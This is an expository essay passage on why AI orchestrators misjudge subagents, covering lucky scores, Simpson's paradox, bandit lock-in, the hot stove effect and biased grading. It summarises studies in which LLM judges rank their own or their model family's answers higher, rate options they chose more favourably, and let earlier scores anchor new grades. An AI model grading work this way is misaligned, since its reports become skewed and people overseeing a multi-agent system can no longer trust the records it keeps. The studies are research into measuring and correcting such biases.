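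The winner's score usually drops on a second test because its first score was partly luck. If the orchestrator gives the winner of the ten-agent trial another ten tasks, its expected score falls from 0.90 to 0.70, and the agent that came last should rise from 0.47 to 0.70. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones. A developer who saw only the winner's drop could easily blame a recent change to its prompt. A developer who rewrote the worst agent's prompt after the first test would probably see an improvement even if the new prompt did nothing.

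Smith and Winkler's remedy is a form of shrinkage, which pulls a score based on little evidence towards the group average. A router trained on a small set of results needs a similar correction, because it can also overrate an agent that was lucky.

### When an extreme record signals unreliability

If the orchestrator has tested all its agents equally, the agent with the best record is still the best choice, although it will probably perform worse than its score suggests. If some records are less reliable than others, a different agent may be the better choice.

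Suppose half of all agents have a true success rate of 0.8 and half have 0.6, and the orchestrator has tested some on three tasks and others on 100. An agent with a true rate of 0.8 completes all three tasks 51% of the time, and an agent with a true rate of 0.6 does so 22% of the time. Almost no agent completes all 100 tasks, so nearly all perfect scores come from agents tested on three. Agents with perfect scores have an average true rate of about 0.74. Scores between 0.75 and 0.90 can only come from agents tested on 100 tasks, and those agents have an average true rate of almost exactly 0.80. An orchestrator that ranks agents by score alone therefore puts the agents with perfect scores first, although they are worse on average than the agents that scored between 0.75 and 0.90.

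In 2012 the organisational researchers Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu described a similar reversal with a different cause. As Liu and Tsay (2023) explain in *A normative theory of luck*, performance in the 2012 model depends on merit and on how strongly early success feeds later success. The strength of this feedback varies much more between competitors than merit does, so an extreme result is mostly a sign of strong feedback, which can turn a little early luck into a huge lead. Competitors just below the top have the highest expected merit.

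Liu and Tsay illustrate this with 8,297 acts in the US Billboard 100 between 1980 and 2008. Acts with a top-20 hit reached only about 40th to 45th place on average with their next single. The acts with the best predicted rank for their next single had peaked between 22nd and 30th. Chart positions fit the theory well because listeners hear more of what is already popular. An agent's success rate has no such feedback if the orchestrator checks each result independently. But the number of jobs an agent has done, or of users who have installed it, could behave much like a music chart.

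Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017), in *When More Selection is Worse*, work out when an extreme result stops being good evidence of skill. In their model, performance equals skill, which is either 0 or 1 with equal probability, plus luck. If luck follows a normal distribution, higher performance is always stronger evidence of high skill. About 76% of agents that perform above 1 are highly skilled, and the share rises to 94% among those above 3. If luck follows a "long-tailed" distribution, in which very large values are rare but not extremely rare, higher performance eventually becomes weaker evidence. For one such distribution, the t-distribution with one degree of freedom, the share is 67% above 1 but only 53% above 10. Under this distribution, luck above 10 is almost as likely as luck above 9, so an extra point of skill barely changes an agent's chance of performing above 10.

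Denrell and colleagues simulated 50 firms and replaced the worst-performing 10% in every period. When each firm kept its initial luck, drawn from a long-tailed distribution, the share of skilled firms rose at first and then fell back towards half. When they redrew the luck every period from the same distribution, the share kept rising. This is a reason for an orchestrator to test agents on fresh tasks. Repeated runs on tasks that happen to suit an agent, or that it saw in training, don't remove that luck from its record.

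### Easy subtasks and close guidance

More testing reduces the effect of luck, but it doesn't help if an agent's record comes from easier work. Suppose A and B each complete 100 subtasks, some easy and some hard. On the hard ones, their true success rates are the usual 60% for A and 40% for B.

| | Easy subtasks | Hard subtasks | All subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 19 of 20 (95%) | 48 of 80 (60%) | 67 of 100 (67%) |
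| B | 68 of 80 (85%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 76 of 100 (76%) |

A is better at both types, but B has the better overall record because most of its subtasks were easy. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. If the orchestrator relies on the overall rates and gives B an equal mix of easy and hard subtasks, it can expect 62.5 successes per 100, compared with 77.5 from A. On hard subtasks alone, it overrates B by 36 percentage points. Ten thousand subtasks in the same proportions would give the same misleading overall rates. An orchestrator could cause this problem itself by recognising that A is better at hard work and giving A most of it, which would lower A's overall rate.

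Real coding agents also do different mixes of work. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,156 pull requests, which are code changes submitted to a project's maintainers for approval. Maintainers accepted 82.1% of the agents' documentation changes but only 66.1% of their new features. Bug fixes made up 41.6% of GitHub Copilot's pull requests, while new features made up 52.5% of Claude Code's. An agent's overall acceptance rate therefore depends partly on what people asked it to do.

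The mix of task types doesn't fully explain the differences between agents' records. OpenAI's Codex had a higher overall acceptance rate than Devin, a coding agent from Cognition AI, at 77.9% against 61.6%. Devin led on changes to tests by 64.7% to 59.6%, although that gap wasn't statistically significant. Codex led on bug fixes by 83.0% to 45.6%, a gap far too large to attribute to the mix of task types. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) also found that Codex was ahead in most categories and that documentation was easier to get accepted. But it put Codex's acceptance rate for new features above 80%, whereas no agent exceeded 72.6% in the study by Pinna and colleagues. That study counted only closed pull requests that someone other than the creator had reviewed or commented on, which may explain much of the difference.

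Help from a person can also inflate an agent's record, though the size of the effect is hard to establish. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simpson's Paradox*, compared 33,596 pull requests with and without a label naming a co-author, usually a human. Within individual agents, the label often went with better results. Copilot's merge rate was 47.4% with a co-author and 6.2% without, and Devin's was 55.1% with and 21.6% without. Across all agents combined, maintainers merged only 53.8% of the co-authored requests and 79.8% of the others, but most of the requests without the label came from Codex, which had a high merge rate and rarely used the label.

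Those gaps mostly disappeared under closer comparison. Devin's gap shrank from 33.5 points to 1.6 when Yu and colleagues compared requests within the same software projects. Many of Copilot's requests without a co-author were unfinished drafts. When the comparison included only requests with several commits (saved sets of changes), Copilot's gap within projects fell to 4.8 points. That comparison had only 38 Copilot requests without a co-author, so it could have missed a fairly large effect.

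A different measure of human involvement was more consistently linked to success. Maintainers merged 82.0% of requests whose records named a human as both the author of the changes and the person who applied them, compared with 47.6% of those that named a bot in both roles. A large gap remained among requests from the same agent and among requests with similar numbers of commits. People may put more effort into requests that already look promising, so the study can't show that their help caused the success. Still, an orchestrator that plans to run an agent without supervision should be wary of a record the agent earned with human help.

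### Whether models discount such evidence

A careful orchestrator would give less weight to a success on an easier task or with close guidance. In October, Chu and Huang (2026) tested whether language models do this in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*. They wrote 324 scenarios in which a model makes three decisions in a row about an imperfect partner, such as whether to delegate a job, check the work, help the partner or pay for a backup. The instructions give all relevant probabilities and costs, so the researchers could calculate the best choice at every step.

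In one scenario, a partner does a job of type X, then one of type Y, then another of type X. For each type, the partner has a 70% chance of being good. It succeeds 90% of the time if it is good and 30% of the time if it is not. A success on the first job raises the chance that it is good at X to 87.5%. A software change then makes that evidence less reliable and lowers the chance to 72.5%, which gives the partner a 73.5% chance of completing the last job. Failure would cost 12, so delegating has an expected cost of 3.18. A guaranteed backup costs 3.5, so the model should delegate. If the first job had failed, the expected cost of delegating would be 5.88 and the model should pay for the backup. The result on Y should not affect the decision, because ability at Y is unrelated to ability at X.

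GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three steps in 314 of the 324 scenarios (96.9%). The other six models did so in 56.5% (Qwen3.8 27B) to 81.5% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of scenarios. Qwen and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed some scenarios because the scoring program couldn't read their replies.

Chu and Huang regard success under guidance as weak evidence that a partner can work alone, and in 28 of their scenarios the partner loses its assistance partway through. They don't report each model's accuracy on those 28. Their closest published test uses pairs of histories in which the partner's results differ but the best decision stays the same, as with the job of type Y. There were only five such pairs. Five models answered all of them correctly, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen each missed one. So current models can mostly ignore a success when the instructions make clear that it is irrelevant. That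 is easier than realising, without being told, that most of B's 76% came from easy subtasks.

Most of the mistakes came in turning evidence into a decision. The best choice changed in 31 of the 36 pairs of histories. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly changed or kept its choice in all 36, but it picked the best action in both histories in only 31 pairs. For example, after a partner had succeeded under a basic contract, Sonnet moved to a more expensive contract that it didn't need. It also paid for a test in 29 of 32 scenarios where testing wasn't worth the cost. Better information about the partner didn't reliably fix such errors. When the researchers supplied the exact probabilities in 24 scenarios, GPT-6 Luna corrected four decisions but got three wrong that it had previously got right.

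Several models were also poor at learning about a partner through ordinary work. In 15 scenarios, the best first choice had a slightly higher immediate cost but revealed something useful for later. In one, a model could reserve the routes suggested by two advisers, at an expected cost of 1.837, or follow one adviser's route, at 1.860. Following one adviser showed whether that adviser was any good and lowered the expected total cost over three rounds from 9.28 to 8.68. Sol made the better long-term choice in all 15 scenarios, Sonnet in one and Haiku in none. Yet in seven matched scenarios where the model could buy an explicit audit that gave the same kind of information, Sonnet bought it every time.

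## How an early favourite keeps the work when rivals go untested

Under selective feedback, an agent that gets ahead through luck receives the next subtask, so the next result also comes from that agent. Its record grows while the other agents' records stay the same, so the orchestrator has no new reason to choose one of them.

Researchers study this situation as the multi-armed bandit problem. A player repeatedly chooses among options, or "arms", with unknown payoffs and sees only the payoff of the chosen one. A greedy player always picks the option with the highest average payoff so far.

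### From one lucky result to lock-in

Suppose an orchestrator tries A (60%) and B (40%) once each and then follows the greedy rule.

| First results | Chance | Who gets the work afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeds, B fails | 36% | A, permanently |
| A fails, B succeeds | 16% | B, permanently |
| Both fail | 24% | Whichever succeeds first |
| Both succeed | 24% | Usually A, after some switching |

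If A fails its first subtask and B succeeds at its first, A's average is 0 and B's is 1. B's average drops if B fails later subtasks, but it never reaches 0 because B's record includes a success. A's average stays at 0 because A gets no more work, so B keeps the work for ever.

The chance of this start is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. When it happens, the orchestrator loses about 200 successes over the next 1,000 subtasks, so the expected loss across all starts is at least 0.16 × 200 = 32. Ties add to this loss. If both agents fail and the orchestrator breaks ties at random, B is the first to succeed 40% of the time, which adds nearly 10 percentage points to B's chance of keeping the work. B also gets the work in some cases where both succeed. Altogether, B keeps the work about 30% of the time, for an expected loss of roughly 60 successes. The greedy rule is still better than assigning every subtask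 at random, which would lose 100.

*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for any number of agents. In its example, one agent succeeds 75% of the time and all the others 25%. With two agents, the chance that the better one fails its only test and the weaker one passes is 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. In that case, each later subtask yields half a success less on average, so the expected regret over T subtasks is at least (T − 1)/32, or about 31 successes in 1,000 subtasks. This regret is linear, meaning that it grows in proportion to T, so the expected loss per subtask does not shrink over time.

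More agents make a bad start more likely, because any one of the weak agents might pass its test. With ten agents in the same example, there is a 23% chance that the best one fails while at least one other passes, and the expected loss rises to about 115 successes in 1,000. The theorem proves only that such cases exist, but the argument applies to any two agents with different success rates, as long as the better one can fail and the weaker one can succeed. If the better agent's rate is p and the weaker one's is q, the expected loss per subtask is at least (1 − p) × q × (p − q), which is 0.032 for A and B.

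A longer trial makes lock-in less likely because A's score is less likely to be below B's true success rate when A stops getting work. If A's score is below that rate, B can keep the lead indefinitely by performing at its true rate. If A's score is above it, B's score will eventually fall past A's and A will get another chance. With ten tests each, A scores below B's true rate only if it succeeds three times or fewer, which happens about 5% of the time.

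Even when the orchestrator does correct its mistake, it may take a long time. Suppose B has a score of 0.65 from 200 earlier results and now succeeds on exactly 40% of its subtasks:

| A's score (true rate 0.60) | Subtasks before B's score falls to A's | Successes lost meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 50 | 10 |
| 0.50 | 300 | 60 |
| 0.45 | 800 | 160 |
| 0.35 | Never | 200 per 1,000 |

The orchestrator can also estimate B's score precisely without establishing whether B is better than A. After 1,000 subtasks, the standard error of B's score is about 1.5 percentage points, but A's score may still be based on a single failure.

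### The hot stove effect

If B keeps the work after its lucky start, its score is close to 0.40 after a few hundred subtasks. B was overrated at first, but it now keeps the work because A is underrated.

An overrated agent gets work, and its results bring its score down, but an underrated agent gets no work that could bring its score up. Honest feedback therefore corrects overrating much better than underrating. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect. *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect* traces the name to Mark Twain's observation that a cat that has jumped on a hot stove will never jump on one again, but won't jump on a cold one either.

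Denrell (2024) shows in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that an orchestrator can underrate an agent just by giving it fewer subtasks after a bad start, without shutting it out completely. Suppose A's true success rate is 0.60, and the orchestrator gives it two subtasks, then one more if it fails both and ten more otherwise. After two failures, A's final score averages only 0.20, because one more result can't raise it much. After two successes, it averages 0.67, because ten more results bring it closer to the true rate. Across all possible starts, A's score averages 0.55, 5 points too low, even though the orchestrator records every result correctly. Denrell proves that the final average is too low for any distribution of results, provided that a better start always leads to more tests. The bias disappears as the number of tests grows, but an agent with little work may never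 get enough tests for that to happen.

A more careful orchestrator would trust a score based on three results less than one based on twelve. Denrell also considers a Bayesian learner, who starts from the average ability of all agents and gives each new result its proper weight. The learner's estimates are right on average. But if abilities and results follow normal distributions, more than half of the final estimates are still below the average ability, balanced by fewer estimates that are further above it. Proper weighting makes the orchestrator less certain about A, but the orchestrator still has to give A more work to find out how good it is.

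The hot stove effect can follow the optimizer's curse. Once the lucky winner of a trial gets the work, its score falls towards its true rate, while the losers' unlucky scores stay where they were. An orchestrator that has run for a long time may therefore have an accurate score for its favourite and scores that are too low for many of the others.

According to Denrell and March, this kind of learning is biased against risky and new options. An agent with very uneven results is more likely to start badly, and a new agent has few other results to offset a bad one. They also find that slower, less precise or more forgetful learning reduces the bias. An orchestrator that updates its scores slowly won't abandon A after one failure, but it also takes longer to drop a bad agent.

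People can stay with a favourite even when they see how the alternative performs. *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments* tested how people adapted as an option became better or worse over time. When they saw only the results of their own choices, they picked the better option 44% of the time if the changing option improved and 67% if it declined. When they saw the results of both options, the figures were 52% and 64%, so full feedback narrowed the gap from 23 points to 12.

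Early success may also change how people respond to later failures. In the *Confidence Freeze* (2026) experiment, early success roughly doubled the odds that a participant would lock in on one option. It also weakened participants' response to a run of losses, though this effect was only just statistically significant. If language models behave similarly, an orchestrator might stay with a failing favourite longer than the greedy rule would.

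### Language models choosing between two peers

Choi and colleagues tested whether a language model avoids lock-in when it delegates. The model had to assign simple arithmetic questions, such as "What is 10 + 32?", to one of two peers, each a program that answered correctly with a fixed probability. Before every choice, the prompt listed how often the model had chosen each peer and how often that peer had been right. It also included a warning that a peer with very few attempts might be underexplored. Each run lasted 50 rounds, with 30 runs per setting for each of Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5.

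In the main setting, one peer was right 60% of the time and the other 50%. The models' choices clustered at two extremes, with nearly all 50 questions going to the better peer in many runs and to the worse peer in many others. A standard bandit algorithm, which adds a bonus to the scores of peers that have been tested less, mostly settled on the better peer but still tried the other occasionally.

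The same pattern appeared when the researchers varied the first peer's success rate from 10% to 90% and kept the second at 50%. Qwen often gave nearly every question to the first peer, even when that peer was right only 10% of the time. Giving that peer all 50 questions would produce about 20 fewer correct answers than giving them all to the second. GPT-5 explored more than the other two models, but it still often settled on one peer too early.

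A further test used success rates of 60% and 40%, the same as those of A and B. Qwen gave most of the last ten questions to the worse peer in 50% of runs, no better than picking a peer at random at the start and keeping it. The greedy rule, which follows the success rates in the prompt, would have favoured the worse peer in only about 30% of runs, so greed alone does not explain Qwen's result. When a separate program calculated the scores with exploration bonuses and Qwen only had to read them, the rate fell to zero.

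Choi and colleagues also had a group of four models answer difficult science questions from GPQA, a multiple-choice test. GPT-5, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B each answered alone, then had three rounds in which to consult another model's latest answer and revise their own. Over 99 questions, GPT-5 chose to consult Qwen in 294 of 297 interactions.

This looks like an extreme case of lock-in, although Qwen was a sensible choice at first. It answered 35% of the questions correctly on its own, compared with 28% for Llama and 10% for Mistral. After the models had revised their answers for one round, Mistral's accuracy had risen to 46% and Qwen's had fallen to 24%. Mistral was still ahead after the second round. GPT-5 had therefore picked the best available peer for the first round and a worse one for the next two, and it rarely consulted the others, which could have revealed the change.

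The information GPT-5 saw may have encouraged this habit. A peer it had never consulted had a past performance score of zero. A consulted peer's score depended on whether GPT-5 then answered correctly, which it did about two-thirds of the time. Almost any peer it chose first would therefore have earned a positive score and moved ahead of the untried ones, just as B does after one success. It isn't clear how much the habit hurt GPT-5's accuracy, which still rose from 64% to 66% over the three rounds.

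These models are now fairly old. The newest in the two-peer test, GPT-5, came out in August 2025. Another GPQA experiment, with GPT-5, GPT-4, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano, found that models choosing for themselves had about the same regret as models using the researchers' exploration method. That may only be because the four models were closer in ability, so a wrong choice did less harm. With the exploration method, average accuracy after the last round was still 2 points higher in the learning phase and 4 points higher on later questions. The experiment doesn't show whether the newer models would avoid locking in on a weak peer.

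The contrast between GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 in Chu and Huang's scenarios suggests that newer models differ greatly in how readily they explore, but those scenarios lasted only three rounds. Repeating the 50-round test with current models would be cheap and would measure this difference much more directly.

### Greed, repetition and rigidity

Studies of single models in bandit tasks help to distinguish the habits that can produce lock-in. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tested Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. With ten buttons and 50 turns, the smallest model tried only 40% of the buttons on average, and the two larger ones tried 65%. They did almost all of their exploring in the first ten turns. With 20 buttons, even the largest model tried only 45%. An orchestrator with this habit would leave many of its agents untested.

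The smallest model also showed frequency bias, a tendency to repeat whichever action appeared most often in its history, even if that action had earned low rewards. When the history contained many repetitions, it chose the repeated action 96% of the time, compared with 14% for the largest model. If a small model acted as orchestrator and read a raw log of past assignments, an agent could get more work just because its name appeared often. Success rates alone would not reveal this, since the agent would keep the work even after its score fell below a rival's. The largest model had mostly lost this bias but was still greedy.

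Knowing a better rule doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. Schmied and colleagues asked the largest Gemma model to write out a standard exploration algorithm, calculate its values and then act on them. The model identified the right option in 87% of its explanations. Even then, it chose the best option it had already tried 58% of the time and the option the algorithm recommended only 21% of the time. An orchestrator may therefore explain why it should test a neglected agent and still give the subtask to its favourite.

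Training can improve a model's average results without making it reliable in this respect. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on bandit problems with five options. In one version, they used reinforcement learning to reward the model for matching the choices of the same kind of exploration algorithm. This raised the larger model's average reward over 300 turns from 0.79 to 1.05, slightly above the algorithm's 1.04.

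But in 9.4% of its runs, the trained model never chose the best option after turn 150. The original model never abandoned the best option this way, mainly because its choices were scattered. It picked the option with the best average only 65% of the time, compared with 97% after training. A purely greedy rule abandoned the best option in 25% of runs, and the exploration algorithm did so in 4.7%. Each was run only 64 times, so the trained model abandoned the best option in six runs and the algorithm in three. That is too few to say that the trained model was worse than the algorithm it learned from.

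The trained model's written reasoning suggests how this happened. In the standard algorithm, the bonus for an idle option grows as the total number of turns increases, so the option eventually gets another try. The trained model usually wrote a formula in which an option's bonus depended only on how often the model had chosen it, so both the option's average and its bonus stayed the same once the model stopped choosing it. After a bad start, A could permanently lose the work to B under this formula, even though the formula appears to include exploration.

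Schmied and colleagues seem to report the opposite effect of reinforcement learning. After training, their smallest Gemma model tried about 12 percentage points more of the ten buttons, and its regret fell. But they counted how many options a model tried at least once, while Chen and colleagues checked whether it ever came back to the best one. A model could try every agent once and still drop the best of them after a single failure, so an orchestrator needs both to try more agents at the start and to return to them later. The two studies also trained different models, and Schmied and colleagues' runs lasted only 50 turns, which leaves less time for permanent abandonment to show.

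### When concentration is right

An orchestrator may be right to give one agent nearly all the work. If A is the best agent for a type of subtask, it should get most of those subtasks, because each one given to B instead yields 0.2 fewer successes on average. A lopsided record of assignments can't show whether the orchestrator has found the best agent or has just stopped testing the others.

*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) provides some support for this objection. DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 repeatedly chose between two planets in search of gold, with 200 runs of 100 turns in each condition. When one planet paid off 75% of the time and the other 25%, the models chose the better one on 95 to 98% of turns at the least random settings. They earned about 73 or 74 rewards per 100 turns, close to the 75 expected from always choosing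 the better planet.

When both planets gave a reward 25% of the time, the models were almost as rigid. With the same settings, they gave at least 80% of their choices to a single planet in 90 to 97% of runs. This did not lower their expected reward, since the planets were equally good, but it shows that they settled on a favourite even when neither planet was better. DeepSeek and Gemini changed planets after only about 3% of failures, and GPT-4.1 after about 9%.

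The near-perfect result with unequal planets is also less impressive than it looks, because the models almost always began with Planet X, which was always the better planet in that condition. The experiment doesn't show how often they would have found the better planet if it had been Planet Y. Swapping the two would have been a simple way to check.

Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, didn't reliably help either. The models kept most of their rigidity. At the highest setting, Gemini switched more often but chose the better planet on only 65% of turns. Useful exploration means trying the agents with too little evidence, and general randomness doesn't target them.

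Choi and colleagues' results also show that concentration can help in one setting and hurt in another. When their four different models worked on mathematics problems, average accuracy at the end of the learning phase was 62% if the models chose whom to consult and 56% if they consulted at random. GPT-5 was far better than the rest at these problems, so the weaker models may have gained by consulting it often. In a different test, ten copies of Qwen each had one passage of text, and the useful passages went to different copies for each question, so no copy could always be the best one to consult. Accuracy in the learning phase was 23% when the copies chose whom to consult and 27% when they consulted at random.

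The length of the job also matters. In Chen and colleagues' study, the greedy rule and the exploration algorithm both averaged a reward of 0.91 over the first 50 turns. By turn 300, the greedy rule's average was 1.01 and the algorithm's was 1.04, a small difference given that the greedy rule had abandoned the best option in a quarter of its runs. A short test, or one that reports only averages, could easily miss the problem. For a job with 20 subtasks, an orchestrator might reasonably keep an early favourite, because it would have little time to use what it learned about the others. For thousands of subtasks of the same type, even a few dozen tests of a neglected agent would be a very small loss compared with leaving B in A's place.

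## How grading, shared credit and shared scores make the error grow

If B has a score of 0.65 but succeeds on only 40% of its subtasks, its results should lower the score. That works only if the orchestrator learns the true results. Someone has to grade the work, decide which agent earned the credit or the blame, and enter the result in a record that other orchestrators may share. Mistakes in these steps can keep B's score high or raise a score that started out accurate.

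### Grading one's own choice

When a subtask has a clear check, such as an automated test, the grader's opinion hardly matters. For a literature review or a design, a language model often does the grading, and that model may be the orchestrator that picked the agent.

People tend to remember and describe the options they chose more favourably than the ones they rejected, a tendency psychologists call choice-supportive bias. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* (Zhuang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models for this bias. One agent chose between two job candidates, each with three good traits, three bad ones and three neutral ones. An evaluating agent was then told which candidate had been chosen and explained the neutral traits. The traits were assigned at random, so a fair evaluator would have treated both candidates' neutral traits alike. GPT-4o rated each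 explanation from −5 (critical) to 5 (favourable).

In one comparison, explanations averaged 2.30 for the chosen candidate and −1.6 for the rejected one. Changing "was chosen" to "was chosen by you" moved the averages to 3.50 and −2.3, widening the gap from 3.9 points to 5.8. The 284 people who did a similar task had a gap of about 4.3. These models are now old. They were also interpreting ambiguous traits, which leaves more room for bias than judging a program that crashes, but much of what subagents send back is ambiguous too.

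A separate grader may help. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) let models revise their answers to two-option questions after receiving advice. Google's Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5% when it couldn't. The effect disappeared when the prompt credited the first answer to another model. However, Zhuang and colleagues' evaluator favoured the winner even when the prompt didn't describe the choice as the evaluator's own. It is probably safest if the grader doesn't know which agent the orchestrator preferred.

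### Judges that favour their own family

A grader may also favour an agent because the two use related models. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) gave 620 medical questions to eight recent models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Every model answered every question, then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model wrote each one. To separate favouritism from quality, the researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it.

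All eight judges favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. The bias was 2.94 places for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.97 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.32 for Qwen3.8 27B. Judges also placed their family's two answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did, although that figure includes each judge's own answers.

Showing the names weakened the bias by only 0.09 places, so hiding an agent's name would remove little of it. The judges were presumably responding to the answers, perhaps to a familiar style or to shared ideas about what makes an answer good. Physicians hadn't finished reviewing the answers, so it isn't clear whether a judge or its rivals came closer to the truth. A model that believes something false will approve of an answer that repeats it.

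In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested four older families of open models and found that judges favored answers from their own family, even though no model judged its own answers. Each family's answers received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from that family's judge than from the other judges, and the effect remained after the researchers accounted for human preferences. It shrank by 61% when they adjusted for how predictable the text was to each judge, which suggests that familiarity explains much of it. A bonus of that size wouldn't put B ahead of A, whose true rate is 20 points higher, but it could reverse the order of two agents closer in ability.

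There is also evidence against self-preference in blind grading. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had ten models rate sets of 20 story elements that models had picked from a shared list of 200, so writing style couldn't reveal who had made each selection. Most judges gave their own selections higher average scores, but the difference vanished once the researchers controlled for the selections' quality and the judges' strictness, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. Labeling a selection as the judge's own instead of another model's still raised its score by 0.43 points on a 7-point scale, whichever model had made it.

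These results are compatible if familiar text and a claim of ownership can each bias a judge. Both biases might affect an orchestrator when it reads a report from a subagent running on its own model. If all its subagents use that model, the bias favours none of them over the others, so the problem arises mainly when agents come from several vendors.

Vendors' names can also affect the grades if the grader sees them. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) put true and false labels on 30 blog posts. Posts labeled "Claude" did better and posts labeled "Gemini" did worse, whichever model had written them. False labels moved votes for the best post by up to 50 percentage points, but ratings of specific qualities by no more than 12. The study was small, but it suggests that an orchestrator should grade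 against specific criteria instead of asking which result is best.

Reading the grader's explanations is unlikely to reveal the problem. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that judges hardly ever mentioned the source label that had influenced their verdict. Swapping the labels and regrading the same work would be a better check.

### When the old score leaks into the new grade

A grader that sees an agent's current score may use it as a starting point. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to grade 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and a randomly chosen earlier score below 4. Seven of the eight models then gave lower grades, with an average drop of 0.41 points for GPT-4.1 and 0.71 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

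Seeing an earlier label also made a model less likely to correct mistakes. GPT-4.1 reviewed 222 marketing campaign messages that an older model had misclassified. It corrected 21.6% of them when it didn't see the old label and 11.3% when it did.

The researchers tested only low scores, so we can only infer that a high score would inflate grades. But underrated agents do have low scores. If an orchestrator finally gives A a subtask, A's score of 0.35 could lower the grade for good work, and that grade would then correct less of the error than it should.

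A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows how such a leak slows correction. Let e = r − q be the error in an agent's score, and suppose that a fraction h of this error leaks into each grade. The average grade is then q + he instead of q. After each result, the score moves a fraction s of the way towards the grade, so on average

new score = r + s(q + he − r).

Subtracting q from both sides gives

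new error = e × (1 − s(1 − h)).

With s = 0.1 and an initial error of 0.25, like B's when its score is 0.65, the model gives:

| Leak h | Error multiplied by | Updates to halve the error | Error after 20 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 7 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 14 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.98 | 34 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 1.00 | Never | 0.25 |

At h = 1, the grades simply repeat the reputation, and no amount of work can correct it.

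The delay is longer if the score is a plain average of all results, because each new result counts for less. With 200 earlier results and honest grades, B's score takes 50 more subtasks to fall from 0.65 to A's 0.60. With h = 0.8, it takes about 410, and the orchestrator loses about 82 successes instead of 10.

In this model the error grows only if h is above 1, meaning that graders exaggerate an agent's reputation. A more likely cause of growth is a fixed bonus, such as extra credit that a judge gives to agents from its own model family. If every grade for B is 0.25 too high, B's score will climb from an accurate 0.40 to 0.65 and stay there. A leak magnifies the bonus. With a bonus b and a leak h, the error settles at b/(1 − h), so a bonus of 0.05 and a leak of 0.8 also produce an error of 0.25.

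The real leak may be well below 0.8. When GPT-4.1 graded one summary, each extra point in the earlier score raised the new grade by about 0.27 points. If h is 0.27, the half-life is 9 updates, not much longer than with honest grades. On a piece of creative writing, the grade dropped by about the same amount whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9, which looks more like a fixed penalty than a proportional leak. Each result comes from a single text graded by a 2025 model.

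Telling GPT-4.1 to disregard the earlier score didn't reduce the total drop on the summary, although a similar warning protected its accuracy on a second set of marketing messages. Leaving the score out of the grader's prompt is simpler, and is one part of blind grading. People's ratings of each other also drift upwards, partly for social reasons that don't apply to a program.

### Credit and blame in joint work

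Even an unbiased grader can blame the wrong agent for a failure. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent that could search the web with an orchestrator that had to send its searches to subagents. The questions asked for simple facts, such as the publication years of five books. The study tested four models, and each delegated run used the same model as orchestrator and subagent.

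Delegation usually made results worse. Accuracy was lower than the single agent's in 21 of the 32 combinations of model, dataset and period when the orchestrator had to delegate, and in 22 when it could choose whether to. On facts too recent to be in the models' training data, the single agent averaged 75%, compared with 66% for forced delegation and 64% for optional delegation.

Orchestrators caused some of the trouble by altering the question. When asked about *The Night We Met*, a novel from 2026, GPT-5 told its subagent to find the release year of a song with the same title. The subagent correctly answered 2015, which was wrong for the novel. Such mistakes were common. When GPT-5 specified the type of work for a recent title, it was right only 4 to 6% of the time.

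When a garbled instruction leads to a wrong answer, a grader that compares the answer with the user's question will record a failure, although the subagent did what the orchestrator asked. Suppose garbled instructions always make A fail. If the orchestrator garbles more than a third of A's instructions, A's recorded success rate will fall from 60% to below 40%, and B will look better if its own instructions are clear. Stojanovska and colleagues didn't keep reputation scores, so this effect on an agent's record is an inference. A sensible precaution is to grade the answer against both the delegated instructions and the original question, and to attribute the failure to the orchestrator if the answer fails only against the original question.

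Lost information can have the same effect. When a web page refused access, the single agent answered about 73% of the affected questions correctly, compared with 54% under forced delegation and 52% under optional delegation. The single agent could see the error and try another source, but an orchestrator saw only its subagent's final reply. If the orchestrator keeps sending a subagent to a blocked site, the failures are weak evidence of how well that subagent searches.

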